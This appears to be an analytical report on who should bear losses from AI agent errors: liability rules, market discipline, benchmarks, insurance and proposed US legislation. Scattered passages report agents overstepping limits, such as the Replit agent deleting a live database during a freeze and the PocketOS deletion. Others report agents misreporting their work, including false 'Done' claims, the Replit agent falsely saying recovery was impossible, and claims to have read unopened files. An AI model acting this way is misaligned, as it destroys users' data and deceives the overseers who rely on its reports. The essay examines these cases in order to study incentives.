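Permissions and backups protect much less against false reports. If an agent says it has reviewed every file, the deployer can check this only by inspecting the log or repeating the review, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent. The developer has an advantage in preventing false reports even when the deployer is a large and careful company.

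The deployer's incentives are also weaker when an error hurts someone else. Herbosch gives the example of a patient whose doctor relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan. Leaving the loss with the patient achieves nothing, because the patient may not know the system exists. He would let such victims claim against both the developer and the deployer. He also thinks full liability could be too much if an agent brings benefits its developer can't charge for, as when a medical system improves through use and helps future patients. In those cases, public subsidies or insurance could cover part of the cost so that the patient doesn't have to.

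*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes a similar distinction for accident law in general. Because victims also influence risk, it proposes keeping negligence for harm between parties who chose to deal with each other, and dividing responsibility for harm to third parties according to how much each side contributed to causing it.

### Errors that neither side can prevent alone

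The idea of a least-cost avoider fits best when one party can prevent an error without the other's help. As Shavell points out, it assumes that either party's precaution would be enough. That is roughly true of a false "Done", which the developer can usually address more cheaply, and of an order far above the deployer's normal needs, which a spending limit would stop. The assumption fails in the worked example, where calibration prevents no errors unless somebody acts on the flags, and checking without flags costs $60,000 more than calibrating the agent and acting on its flags. Routine mistakes in matching invoices, updating records or answering customers are often like this, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one party will give the other too little reason to do its part.

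Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS could each have prevented the PocketOS deletion or most of its consequences. Railway may have been the least-cost avoider, since it only had to extend its dashboard's existing delay to the older interface. But Railway neither developed nor deployed the agent, so people arguing over whether the developer or the deployer should pay could overlook the cheapest precaution.

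Liability may not produce that precaution even if courts always identify the right party afterwards. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows what the precaution would cost the other. A party that takes care protects both from liability, so each has a reason to wait for the other, and both may do too little. They find that fines can work better, because a company would pay for omitting a required precaution even if no accident followed. Another solution is to let the party that takes the precaution recover its cost from the other.

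They assume an ideal regulator, which is generous for a technology that changes every few months. The problem they describe is also less serious between a vendor and its customer, who can agree in advance who will do what. It is more serious between a vendor and a hosting company that have no contract with each other, as may have been the case for Anysphere and Railway.

Sometimes nobody can tell whose agent made the mistake. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an agent speed up his home internet. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and works with agents from several other companies, and together they connect his house to a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and every company denies responsibility. A court can't determine who could have prevented the error most cheaply until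 it knows which agent made the decision and who controlled it. In a case like this, the first useful precaution is a record that links each action to a company or a person. The vendors have to build it together, because no single vendor's log would cover the whole chain.

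## Whether customers and competition can discipline developers without liability

An agent vendor can have good reason to fix its product even if no court will make it pay for mistakes. In the example of a million actions a month, the vendor could profit from calibration by selling its flags to customers who could tell good flags from bad. If buyers generally reward reliable agents and abandon unreliable ones, the disclaimers and liability caps in vendors' contracts matter much less.

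### The product-liability debate of 2010

The best-known case for relying on markets, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), concerns injuries from ordinary products. It argues that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already bring about. If a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of accident losses, informed buyers will pay for it, so the manufacturer will fit it even if no one can sue. Buyers can also abandon a product they think is dangerous. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although the cars may have had no mechanical fault.

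Liability is also expensive. From several studies of American tort cases, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. Costs on that scale would far exceed the benefits in the million-action example, where calibration saved $60,000 a month overall. If the vendor had to compensate customers for the remaining $360,000 of errors, legal costs could add another $360,000. Compensation would be worthwhile only if settling claims cost less than about 17 cents per dollar paid, which is plausible for automatic refunds but not for lawsuits.

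The evidence on accidents also weakens the case for liability. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Markets also get some of their information from lawsuits, which can uncover dangers that journalists and regulators then publicise. And the studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines compared stricter liability with ordinary negligence, not with a world in which injured customers could not sue at all.

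In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reply to their critics that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They add that the critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents, and leave litigation costs out of the comparison.

The gap in the studies is especially important for agents because contracts and the bar on claims for purely financial loss already leave most customers with little chance of compensation. That is close to the situation nobody has studied. The aircraft and vaccine figures suggest that adding liability changed little in systems that already had plenty, so they are poor evidence about adding it where there is almost none. Polinsky and Shavell also rely partly on regulators to keep products safe, but no agency inspects invoice-matching software the way the Federal Aviation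 Administration inspects aircraft. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are people other than customers.

Courts might also treat agents too harshly because they are new. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that a new product can be safer than an old one and still pose a new kind of risk. Courts might show this bias against an agent that made fewer bookkeeping mistakes than a clerk but occasionally deleted the whole ledger.

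### What customers can see

Polinsky and Shavell concede that buyers respond weakly when losses are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed or concealed. Many agent errors cause losses with at least one of these features.

| Agent error | When the customer finds out | Likely pressure on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a live database | Within hours | Strong, if the customer goes public |
| Orders ten times too many lamps | When the goods or the bill arrive | Moderate, since the customer may blame its own instructions |
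| Matches an invoice wrongly | Weeks later, if a supplier complains | Weak, because each loss is small |
| Leaves a security hole in code | After an attack, perhaps years later | Weak, because few people could trace it to the agent |
| Claims to have read files it never opened | Possibly never | Almost none |

Customers could test agents before buying, but measuring rare errors is expensive. Suppose one invoice agent gets 3% of matches wrong and a rival gets 2% wrong. A customer would have to run both on about 3,800 invoices, and have a person establish the right answer for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. At $10 an invoice, the test would cost $38,000. If the customer handles 1,000 invoices a month and loses $200 per error, the better agent would save it $2,000 a month. The test would then take 19 months to pay for itself, and the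 vendors would probably have replaced both models by then.

An independent tester could spread that cost over thousands of customers, as *Consumer Reports* does for household goods. Polinsky and Shavell think the government could also cheaply publish information about product problems, which would strengthen market penalties and reduce the need for liability.

Developers can miss a decline in quality too. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses. Anthropic later wrote that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting. It is partly encouraging that heavy users noticed and complained, but they were comparing the model with its own recent behaviour, which is easier than comparing two products before choosing one.

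### Lemons and insecure software

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that bad products can drive out good ones when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI agents. Suppose a careful agent costs $85 a month to supply and is worth $100 to a customer, while a careless one costs $50 and is worth $60. If half the agents are careful and customers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $80. The careful vendor loses $5 a month on each customer, so it drops its safeguards or leaves the market. Customers then expect only careless agents and pay no more than $60. Each sale now creates $10 of value a month instead of the $15 that a careful agent would have created.

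Warranties are one way for careful vendors to compete with careless ones. Suppose the careful agent causes $5 of losses a month and the careless one $45. If vendors promised to cover those losses, the careful agent would cost its vendor $90 in total and the careless one $95. The careful vendor could then charge $94 and make a profit, while its rival would lose money at that price. Even a partial warranty, which would leave customers a reason to take care, would give buyers some information about quality. Most agent vendors give buyers no such signal.

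Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Buyers could not verify a vendor's security claims, so they would not pay extra for security. Anderson also argued that when customers find it hard to switch and each new user makes a product more attractive to others, the first firm to win a large market may keep it for years, so it is rational to release a product early and fix it later. Agents have weaker network effects than operating systems did, because one firm's choice of agent matters little to another. But businesses do build instructions, permissions and tests around a particular agent, which makes it hard to switch.

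Anderson also compared American and British banks. An American bank had to refund a disputed cash withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Other differences between the two countries may have contributed, but the comparison is a useful counterexample to the idea that reputation alone makes firms careful.

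### One model provider and many competing firms

Even if customers can judge quality, competition may affect the agent vendor and the model developer differently. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider whose model several competing firms use, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot on it. The chatbot reduces an agency's costs but sometimes gives bad advice, for which the agency pays in lost reputation or penalties. Events happen in this order:

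1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over a fee.
3. Each agency decides how much to invest in further training on its own data.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy works backwards from the last. An agency's cost per sale, before fees, is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

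Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. The agency's own investment is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general training suits an agency's work less well than training on its own data.

Each agency has a target for total safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. Competition raises that target because an agency with lower costs earns more on each sale and also takes sales from its rivals, though the industry gains nothing from sales that move between agencies. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry. If β is 1, the agencies aim for 53% more safety than would maximise industry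 profit.

That is excessive only from the industry's point of view. When the measure also includes consumers' benefits from cheaper and more plentiful services, the best target in this example is about 3% higher than the one the agencies choose. The measure still omits consumers' direct losses from accidents.

The provider collects only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose an improvement would cost it $300,000 and save each of the five agencies $100,000. If each agency bargains separately and keeps half of its saving, the provider collects $250,000 and does not make the improvement, even though the industry would be $200,000 better off. The agencies would pay more if they negotiated as a group. With equal bargaining power, a flat subscription fee and ρ at 0.5, the provider invests only about a quarter of the best amount if the agencies still do some training themselves. When the provider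 does all the training, the result is less clear, because strong competition among the agencies raises what they will pay for safety.

Adding more providers does not solve this in Tsoy's model, because rival offers reduce fees but do not change investment. This result counts against the expectation that competition between model developers will produce more reliable models.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law only moves some of the agencies' existing accident costs to the provider, fees rise to match and nobody's investment or profit changes, much as Coase would predict. The result depends on several conditions:

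- The total amount of liability stays the same.
- Both sides know the costs and can bargain over them.
- They negotiate the agency's own safety investment together with the fee.
- The fee depends on how much the agency uses the model.

A small firm that accepts standard terms with one click does not meet the second or third condition. Liability to outsiders who now recover nothing would be new, so it would not meet the first.

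New liability can raise or lower investment, depending on how much of the harm training can prevent. In the model, the incentive to invest depends on the product of two amounts: the avoidable accident cost per sale, and the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unavoidable costs. Suppose these are 2 cents and 50 cents. A new liability of 1 cent for avoidable harm and 5 cents for unavoidable harm changes them to 3 cents and 45 cents, so the product rises by 35%. If the liability for avoidable harm were only a tenth of a cent, the product would fall by about 5%, because the new liability would mainly make the business less profitable. False reports and skipped checks look fairly avoidable, since inexpensive checks catch many of them, so liability for these faults would be more likely to raise investment.

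The model assumes that everybody knows how training affects accidents, which removes the lemons problem. It also assumes that firms are similar and that using AI gives them a modest cost advantage. It therefore supports the claim that markets can fail even when buyers are well informed more strongly than the claim that markets work when buyers are poorly informed.

### The record of ordinary software

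Software vendors have sold products under similar disclaimers for decades. In 2002 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published an estimate that inadequate software testing cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year, of which users bore $38.3 billion and developers $21.2 billion. Feasible improvements in testing tools and methods could have saved $22.2 billion. These totals are rough because they were extrapolated from surveys in manufacturing and financial services. But bearing a little over a third of the cost was evidently not enough to make developers adopt all the testing that would have paid for itself across the economy.

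Newer totals are much larger but hard to compare with older ones. The Consortium for Information and Software Quality estimated that poor software cost the United States $2.41 trillion in 2022, including cybercrime and failed projects. The estimate does not include a newer breakdown of how the cost is split between developers and users.

Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) found that a software vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value when someone announced a security flaw in its product. The loss was larger in competitive markets and when no patch was ready. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. These findings support the case for market discipline, but they concern specific flaws that an outsider could describe and a vendor could patch. An AI agent's tendency to report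 unfinished work as done is harder to publicise as a specific flaw, and no single patch removes it.

CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% on the day of its outage, but the company later reported a gross retention rate of 97%, meaning that it lost only about 3% of its subscription revenue to departing customers. The failure was public, costly and easy to trace to one vendor, so it met nearly all the conditions under which a damaged reputation should drive customers away. Long contracts, free extras and the difficulty of replacing security software probably explain much of why customers stayed.

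### Replit and the customers who stayed

Replit's response to a database deletion in July 2025 is the best example of reputation disciplining an agent vendor. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

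He described all this publicly as it happened. Without any court involvement, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, and within days the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

The changes addressed the visible failure but did much less about the agent's false statement that recovery was impossible. Lemkin discovered that the statement was false only because he didn't rely on it. Customers of other vendors remained exposed, as the PocketOS deletion showed nine months later.

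Replit does not seem to have lost much business because of the deletion. In September 2025 it raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion, and reported annualised revenue of $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster without the deletion, and Replit's quick response may be partly why customers stayed.

There is little direct evidence that firms change vendors because of unreliable agents. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of respondents had switched model vendors in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had changed nothing. Those who switched cared more about performance than price, which supports the market argument. But performance includes qualities such as speed and coding ability, and the survey did not measure false reports or misplaced confidence separately.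 Technology executives surveyed that year by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that agents were making it harder to switch, because a long workflow tuned to one model may fail with another.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Benchmarks could help with the lemons problem, because they let buyers compare products without running their own tests. But they also give vendors a reason to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward confident guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a model that is only 10% sure scores higher on average by guessing.

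OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy although it is wrong nearly three times as often. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a confidence threshold of *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, so a model that is 60% confident can expect to score 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 and would score higher by abstaining.

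The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Some newer tests penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, which ranks commercial models, introduced one in November 2025 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and added it to its main index in January 2026. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error separately from accuracy. SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which vendors often cite for coding agents, measure only the share of tasks completed.

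For agents, that omission can reverse the ranking a customer would want. Suppose one agent completes 60 tasks out of 100 and reports "Done" every time. Another completes 58 and correctly reports failure on 30 of the other 42. If an unnoticed failure costs $50 and a reported one costs $10 to redo, the first agent's failures cost the deployer $2,000 and the second's cost $900. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks ranks the first agent higher. A vendor that trained its agent to report failures would gain nothing on such a test, and would fall in the ranking if the agent also gave up on a few tasks it could have finished.

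## Insurance for losses caused by agents

An insurer has to pay when an agent deletes a covered customer's files, so it has a financial reason to find out which agents fail and to charge more for covering them. Companies that publish benchmarks lose nothing when an agent they ranked highly causes the same damage. Whether insurers' pricing affects developers depends on who buys the policy, what it excludes and how well the insurer can measure the risk.

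### How insurance can encourage care

An insurer can charge a lower premium to customers who take precautions. It can also refuse to cover those who don't, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. Some insurers inspect their customers. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers sends its own nuclear engineers to power plants and sets premiums partly on what they find. Because an insurer sees claims from many customers, it can notice patterns that no single customer would.

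Suppose one coding agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying data worth $50,000, and a safer rival has a 0.2% chance. The expected annual losses are $500 and $100 per customer. According to Trout, insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, so at 50%, a year's coverage would cost $1,000 for the first agent and $200 for the safer one. A deployer would pay up to $800 a year more for the safer agent, so its vendor could profit from adding safeguards even if no customer could sue. If the insurer can't tell the agents apart, it charges everyone the same and the safer agent loses this advantage.

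### Whose policy pays

A deployer can insure its own losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI, such as a logistics failure that disrupts a supply chain. This protects the deployer but puts little pressure on the vendor. After paying, the insurer can usually take over the deployer's claim against the vendor, but it gets only the rights the deployer had, so the liability cap still applies. The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, yet Trout cites early reports that premiums did not rise substantially. He takes this as a sign that insurers had priced the risk well. The lack of a substantial increase also gave customers little reason to change vendors.

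A deployer's liability insurance, which covers claims by outsiders such as the rental firms, affects the vendor in the same indirect way. The vendor's own liability insurance puts the most direct pressure on it, because the vendor pays the premium. Technology companies usually buy errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers liability for faulty work. Trout thinks it might apply if a carelessly built agent gave wrong information, introduced a bug or made a payment in breach of contract. Premiums typically range from 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout, so $10 million of cover costs between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. A vendor that moved from the top of that range to the bottom would save $270,000 a year, more than the $200,000 cost of the confirmation prompt in the earlier example.

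But an insurer prices only the claims it expects to pay. If a vendor owes at most $120 for $15,000 of lost lecture notes, its insurer has almost no reason to demand a safeguard against deletions. Liability insurance therefore passes on the incentives that the law already creates and adds little to them. The largest developers can also insure themselves through a subsidiary, so that no outside insurer checks their safeguards.

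### What standard policies now exclude

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance. It covers claims over bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

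| Form | Policy it modifies | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. The office uses the same definition in CG 40 48. Coding agents and most business agents clearly meet this definition.

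These forms matter less for agents than the publicity suggests, because general liability insurance was never meant to cover most of the losses that agents cause. Standard policies have long excluded electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so an ordinary policy would probably not have covered a claim over PocketOS's records even without these forms. In the supermarket example, the vendor's policy might have paid for the $20,000 of spoiled food, but one of these exclusions would remove that coverage. The policy probably wouldn't have paid for the $500,000 lost at the tills even without the exclusion.

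An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley could matter more, because Berkley wrote it for errors-and-omissions policies, which do cover financial loss, as well as for policies that protect directors and trustees. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I". The law firm Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes another policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's alleged use of generative AI. If the accountant who used an agent and filed a tax return late had such a policy, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the agent played only a small part in the delay.

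It is uncertain how many customers have lost cover. The Decoder reports that AIG, Great American and Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to the list. State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). But approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion without requiring it to. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal, in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did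 not mention AI. This can help the customer, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses will avoid an activity they can't insure. An exclusion can also make deployers more careful, because they bear the loss themselves, but only if they know about the exclusion. Many companies have lost cover without realising it, according to Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026). Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she benefits if the problem looks serious.

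### New policies for AI errors

HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. It covers the same three kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes. HSB's examples include an AI-powered cleaning robot hitting a customer, and water damage after an employee used a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher. The press release does not mention payout limits or required tests. It also lists no cover for purely financial loss, so the policy would do little for a business whose agent misquotes a refund rule.

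Testudo, a start-up that sells through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed a policy that covers financial loss to third parties from AI errors. It is for companies that use other firms' AI, such as customer-service chatbots. At launch, Testudo would not insure AI developers or vendors, and it promised not to subject customers to invasive audits. Without such audits, the policy is easier to buy, but Testudo learns less about which agents are safe. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

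Other products depend more on measured performance. For years, Munich Re has insured vendors' guarantees about how well their AI will perform. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with testing against its own standard for agents. According to Smart Insurance AI's blog post *AI Agent Liability Insurance in 2026* (2026), Armilla covers inaccuracies and "measurable underperformance" up to $25 million per customer.

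Insurance against underperformance requires an agreed baseline. If the agreed error rate for the invoice agent were 3% and the actual rate rose to 5%, such a policy might pay for the 20 extra errors a month, which would cost $4,000 in total, but not for the usual 30. The insurer would have to measure the original rate carefully, because a vendor that understated it would collect money for ordinary errors.

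### When insurance reduces harm

Trout explains when insurance prevents more harm than it causes by making customers careless. He focuses on catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. He expects insurance to be much less beneficial for small, frequent losses to customers. Trout works at AIUC, which insures agents, but this conclusion hardly helps the company, so his job is no reason to doubt it.

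His framework begins with the reasons a firm might take too little care without insurance. If there are none, insurers have nothing to correct.

| Reason for too little care | How insurance could help | Does it apply to everyday agent errors? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm could not pay for the harm | Premiums make it pay in advance | Rarely to large developers, sometimes to small vendors |
| Customers can't judge safety | An insurer's certificate is more credible than the seller's word | Yes |
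| Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy it | Insurers can fund it together, as American car insurers fund crash tests | Partly |
| One accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | Insurers can organise common standards | Hardly |
| The firm is short of money or focused on quick profits | Insurers can insist on a minimum of care | To some start-ups |
| The firm expects a government rescue | Private cover reduces the need for one | No |
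| Managers underestimate rare disasters | Premiums are a regular reminder of the risk | To deletions, but not to errors they see every week |

Even where there is something to correct, insurers may not make the effort. Trout identifies several conditions that make it more likely.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders are few and large | Checking each one is worth the cost | For developers, but not for most deployers |
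| Each policy could pay out a lot | Insurers study the risk in advance instead of waiting for claims | Seldom; policies above about $100 million get the most attention |
| Liability is clear and stable | Preventing harm is then a better investment than fighting claims | No |
| Losses appear quickly | Insurers can raise premiums while the cause is still fresh | For deletions, but not for security holes |
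| The risk changes slowly | Past claims are a guide to future ones | No, because vendors replace models every few months |
| The insurer specialises or belongs to its policyholders | It has more expertise or a stronger interest in prevention | Specialists are appearing |
| Few insurers compete | Each keeps more of the benefit from preventing losses | Probably not, with several start-ups entering |

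Certification is the part that carries over best, because it directly addresses the lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell good agents from bad ones. An insurer that certifies an agent and then pays for its failures has a reason to certify honestly. Most of the rest applies at best to rare deletions. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes at a few leading developers, and expects a broad requirement covering small losses to achieve little.

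Routine errors are also poorly suited to insurance. The invoice agent's errors cost a predictable $6,000 a month, but an insurer that paid out half its premiums in claims would charge $12,000 a month to cover them.

### Whether insurance makes deployers careless

The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard. Suppose a deployer has a 1% chance each year of losing data worth $100,000, and a separate backup costing $600 a year would reduce the loss to $10,000. Without insurance, the deployer buys the backup because it reduces losses by an average of $900 a year, more than it costs. If insurance covers the whole loss and the premium is the same with or without the backup, the backup saves the deployer nothing.

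Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer has to pay. With a deductible of $20,000, the deployer would pay $20,000 after a deletion without a backup and $10,000 with one. The backup would then save the deployer only $100 a year on average, which is too little to justify buying it. But it would also save the insurer $800 a year, because the remaining $10,000 loss is below the deductible. If the insurer passes that saving on as a discount, the deployer saves $900 a year and buys the backup, just as it would without insurance. The insurer could also make a backup a condition of cover.

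So the reply works if the insurer can check the precaution, which is easy with a backup. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. But insurance against frequent, minor pollution had little benefit and sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

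Liability insurers can also save money by making claims harder to win. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information. A vendor's insurer might likewise want the vendor to keep fewer logs of what its agents did.

### Whether insurers can measure calibration

Insurers can often predict total losses without knowing which customers are riskiest. Trout accepts that pricing the risk of an individual AI company's technology will be very difficult, and expects insurers to rely on things they can easily verify, such as the company's size and industry. A premium based on size might discourage a vendor from selling its agent too widely, but it gives the vendor no reason to improve the agent's confidence estimates. Asking about standard cyber controls, as cyber insurers do, may not help much either, since Kenneally says those controls made no difference in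 92% of AI incidents.

Measuring calibration on routine work is not especially hard. If an agent claims 95% confidence but succeeds only 85% of the time, checking about 100 tasks would usually reveal the gap, at a cost of $1,000 if each check costs $10. Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence several times larger than this 10-point gap.

However, an insurer with a sensible deductible pays only for rare errors, such as the deletions in the earlier example, which happened once in 100,000 commands. To distinguish that agent reliably from one twice as dangerous, an insurer would need records of about a million commands. The vendor's customers run 2 million a year, so an insurer that covered all of them would need six months to collect those records. One that covered a tenth of them would need five years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. An insurer could instead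 judge agents by their calibration on routine tasks, but nobody has shown that agents whose confidence is accurate on invoices are also less likely to delete databases.

Sharing claims data would shorten the wait. In cyber insurance, two consortiums have only recently begun to pool some claims data, decades after the first policies were sold.

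## Proposed liability rules for AI agents

Insurers can price only the claims that the law allows, but legislators and scholars have proposed many rules that would change what vendors owe. Few of these proposals deal with deleted databases or wrong invoice matches, because most are aimed at chatbots that harm children, hacking or large disasters.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for safety, but prefer existing liability law to new rules. The legal experts she cites doubt that existing law is strong enough. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that warns Congress against open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. None of the federal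 liability bills had become law by early December 2026, and they will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Product liability and the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat every AI system as a product. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. A developer would be liable for carelessness in designing a system or warning about it, for breaking an express promise, and for selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". In design cases, the claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under the Restatement.

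The bill changes the definitions more than the basic test. It counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so a claim would no longer fail because the loss was purely financial. It also counts unexpected behaviour as part of a product's design, which would make it harder for a developer to argue that it never designed its agent to search for keys. And a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause. Lior, the law professor Axios interviewed, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The deletion of a live database might justify the same inference, but one wrong invoice match probably would not.

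Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. It covers contracts with deployers as well as online terms. Compulsory arbitration and bans on class actions would probably be unenforceable. Reasonable liability caps would remain enforceable, under a test much like the one British courts apply to a supplier's standard terms. A $120 cap on liability for $15,000 of lost lecture notes would probably fail that test, while a cap of five times annual fees might pass.

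The bill would help business customers less than individuals. Section 301 lists only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue, although the bill's definitions let a company be a claimant and its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". Baude could therefore sue over his notes, but PocketOS, as a company, probably could not. PocketOS might still rely on section 201 in a lawsuit under state law, because that section also covers unreasonable limits on state-law liability. If a court found Anysphere's cap unreasonable, PocketOS could claim more than six months' fees, but it would still have to show that Anysphere had broken a promise or was otherwise liable.

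The bill also does little to keep deployers careful. They are liable only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, or if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. Otherwise, if a solvent developer is part of the case, the court must dismiss the deployer at the deployer's request. A company that leaves a powerful key in a file has not modified the system or intentionally misused it. State negligence law might still hold the company liable, but the bill has no express rule that reduces a careless claimant's compensation.

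Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors say it would hold companies accountable "without stifling innovation" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Both claims are predictions, and which one is right depends on how much liability developers would face.

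Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises the narrower objection that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed. Liability created after an accident cannot have made anyone more careful beforehand, so the sponsors could drop this provision with almost no effect on incentives to prevent harm.

States could pass a similar rule themselves. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model product liability bill for states to adopt. It would void contracts between businesses that shift liability from a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models) to others. Under the bill, the travel company from the earlier example would no longer have to cover OpenAI's costs when the company's booking agent cancelled the wrong passenger's ticket. It is less clear that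 the bill would affect a cap on what the travel company itself could recover.

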